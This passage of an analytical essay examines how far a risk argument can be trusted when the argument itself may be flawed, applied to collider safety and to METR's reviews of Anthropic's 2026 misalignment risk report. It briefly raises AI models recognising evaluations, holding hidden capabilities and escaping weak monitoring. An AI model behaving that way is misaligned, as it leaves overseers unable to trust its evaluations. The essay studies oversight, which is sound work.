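If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, the developer would need an ε of about one in 100,000 and some way to justify that number.

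They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated harmful plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. This reply is less convincing, because a system needs to understand only one route to causing harm, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. They argue more convincingly in their last reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so others can check them.

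Writing a specification may be harder than proving that a system meets it. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how anyone would formalise the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Better automatic provers would not solve this problem, because a proof can only confirm that a system follows the rule as written. The approach looks most promising for narrower systems, such as a robot that must not collide with anything, where engineers already write usable specifications.

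### When the safety argument is wrong

The same difficulty affects any calculation of a very small risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

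Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a million. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, that possibility adds ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, most of it from the chance that the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, so a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. They also object to the usual division of uncertainty into "model" and "parameter" uncertainty, which roughly corresponds to misspecification and estimation error, because it leaves out faulty background theories and simple slips. NASA lost a Mars probe to such a slip in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

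Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They also examine an earlier one, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. An influential analysis put the risk that it would create a form of matter that could destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the stated risk. The argument did turn out to be flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out only after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year.

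A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and the total risk depends heavily on the risk that remains if the argument fails. In the first example, lowering that remaining risk from 1% to one in 10,000 brings the total down to 1.1 in a million, almost the report's own figure. Ord and colleagues concede that the remaining risk is the hardest quantity to estimate. A stated risk close to zero can be too low by far more than it can be too high, even if a flaw is equally likely to mean either. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to establish that the actual risk is that small.

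A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If it also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed one time in a million, and the total risk in the example falls back to about one in a million. If a tenth of the flaws in the first argument also undermine the second, the total is about two in a million. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend having other people repeat the calculations, looking for different theories that lead to the same answer, and appointing a team to argue that the risk is real.

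### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies now publish arguments of this kind. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July 2026. This conclusion rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic's list of ways things could go wrong is sufficient. More testing of the listed dangers could not establish that the list is sufficient. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

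Three METR researchers assessed the argument in October 2026 in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

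In terms of the formula, METR saw a substantial chance that Anthropic's argument was flawed, but thought that disaster would be unlikely even then. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance the argument missed serious misalignment. If limited capabilities keep the risk of catastrophe in that case to 0.1%, the possible flaw adds 0.01% to the total risk. If a more capable model raises the risk in that case to 5%, the possible flaw adds 0.5%, fifty times as much, even though nobody has found a new problem with the argument.

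The reviewers were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, so their agreement is limited evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that the risk is high, and reviewers would call it low 95% of the time if it is low and 70% of the time if it is high. A "low" verdict then reduces the 10% only to about 8%. If reviewers would call a high risk low only 10% of the time, the same verdict would reduce it to about 1%.

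The review's independence was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they also missed any evidence that Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version contained examples that the public one omits, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

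METR had much greater access when it examined a different part of the report, on the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster, but without it outside researchers cannot repeat METR's work.
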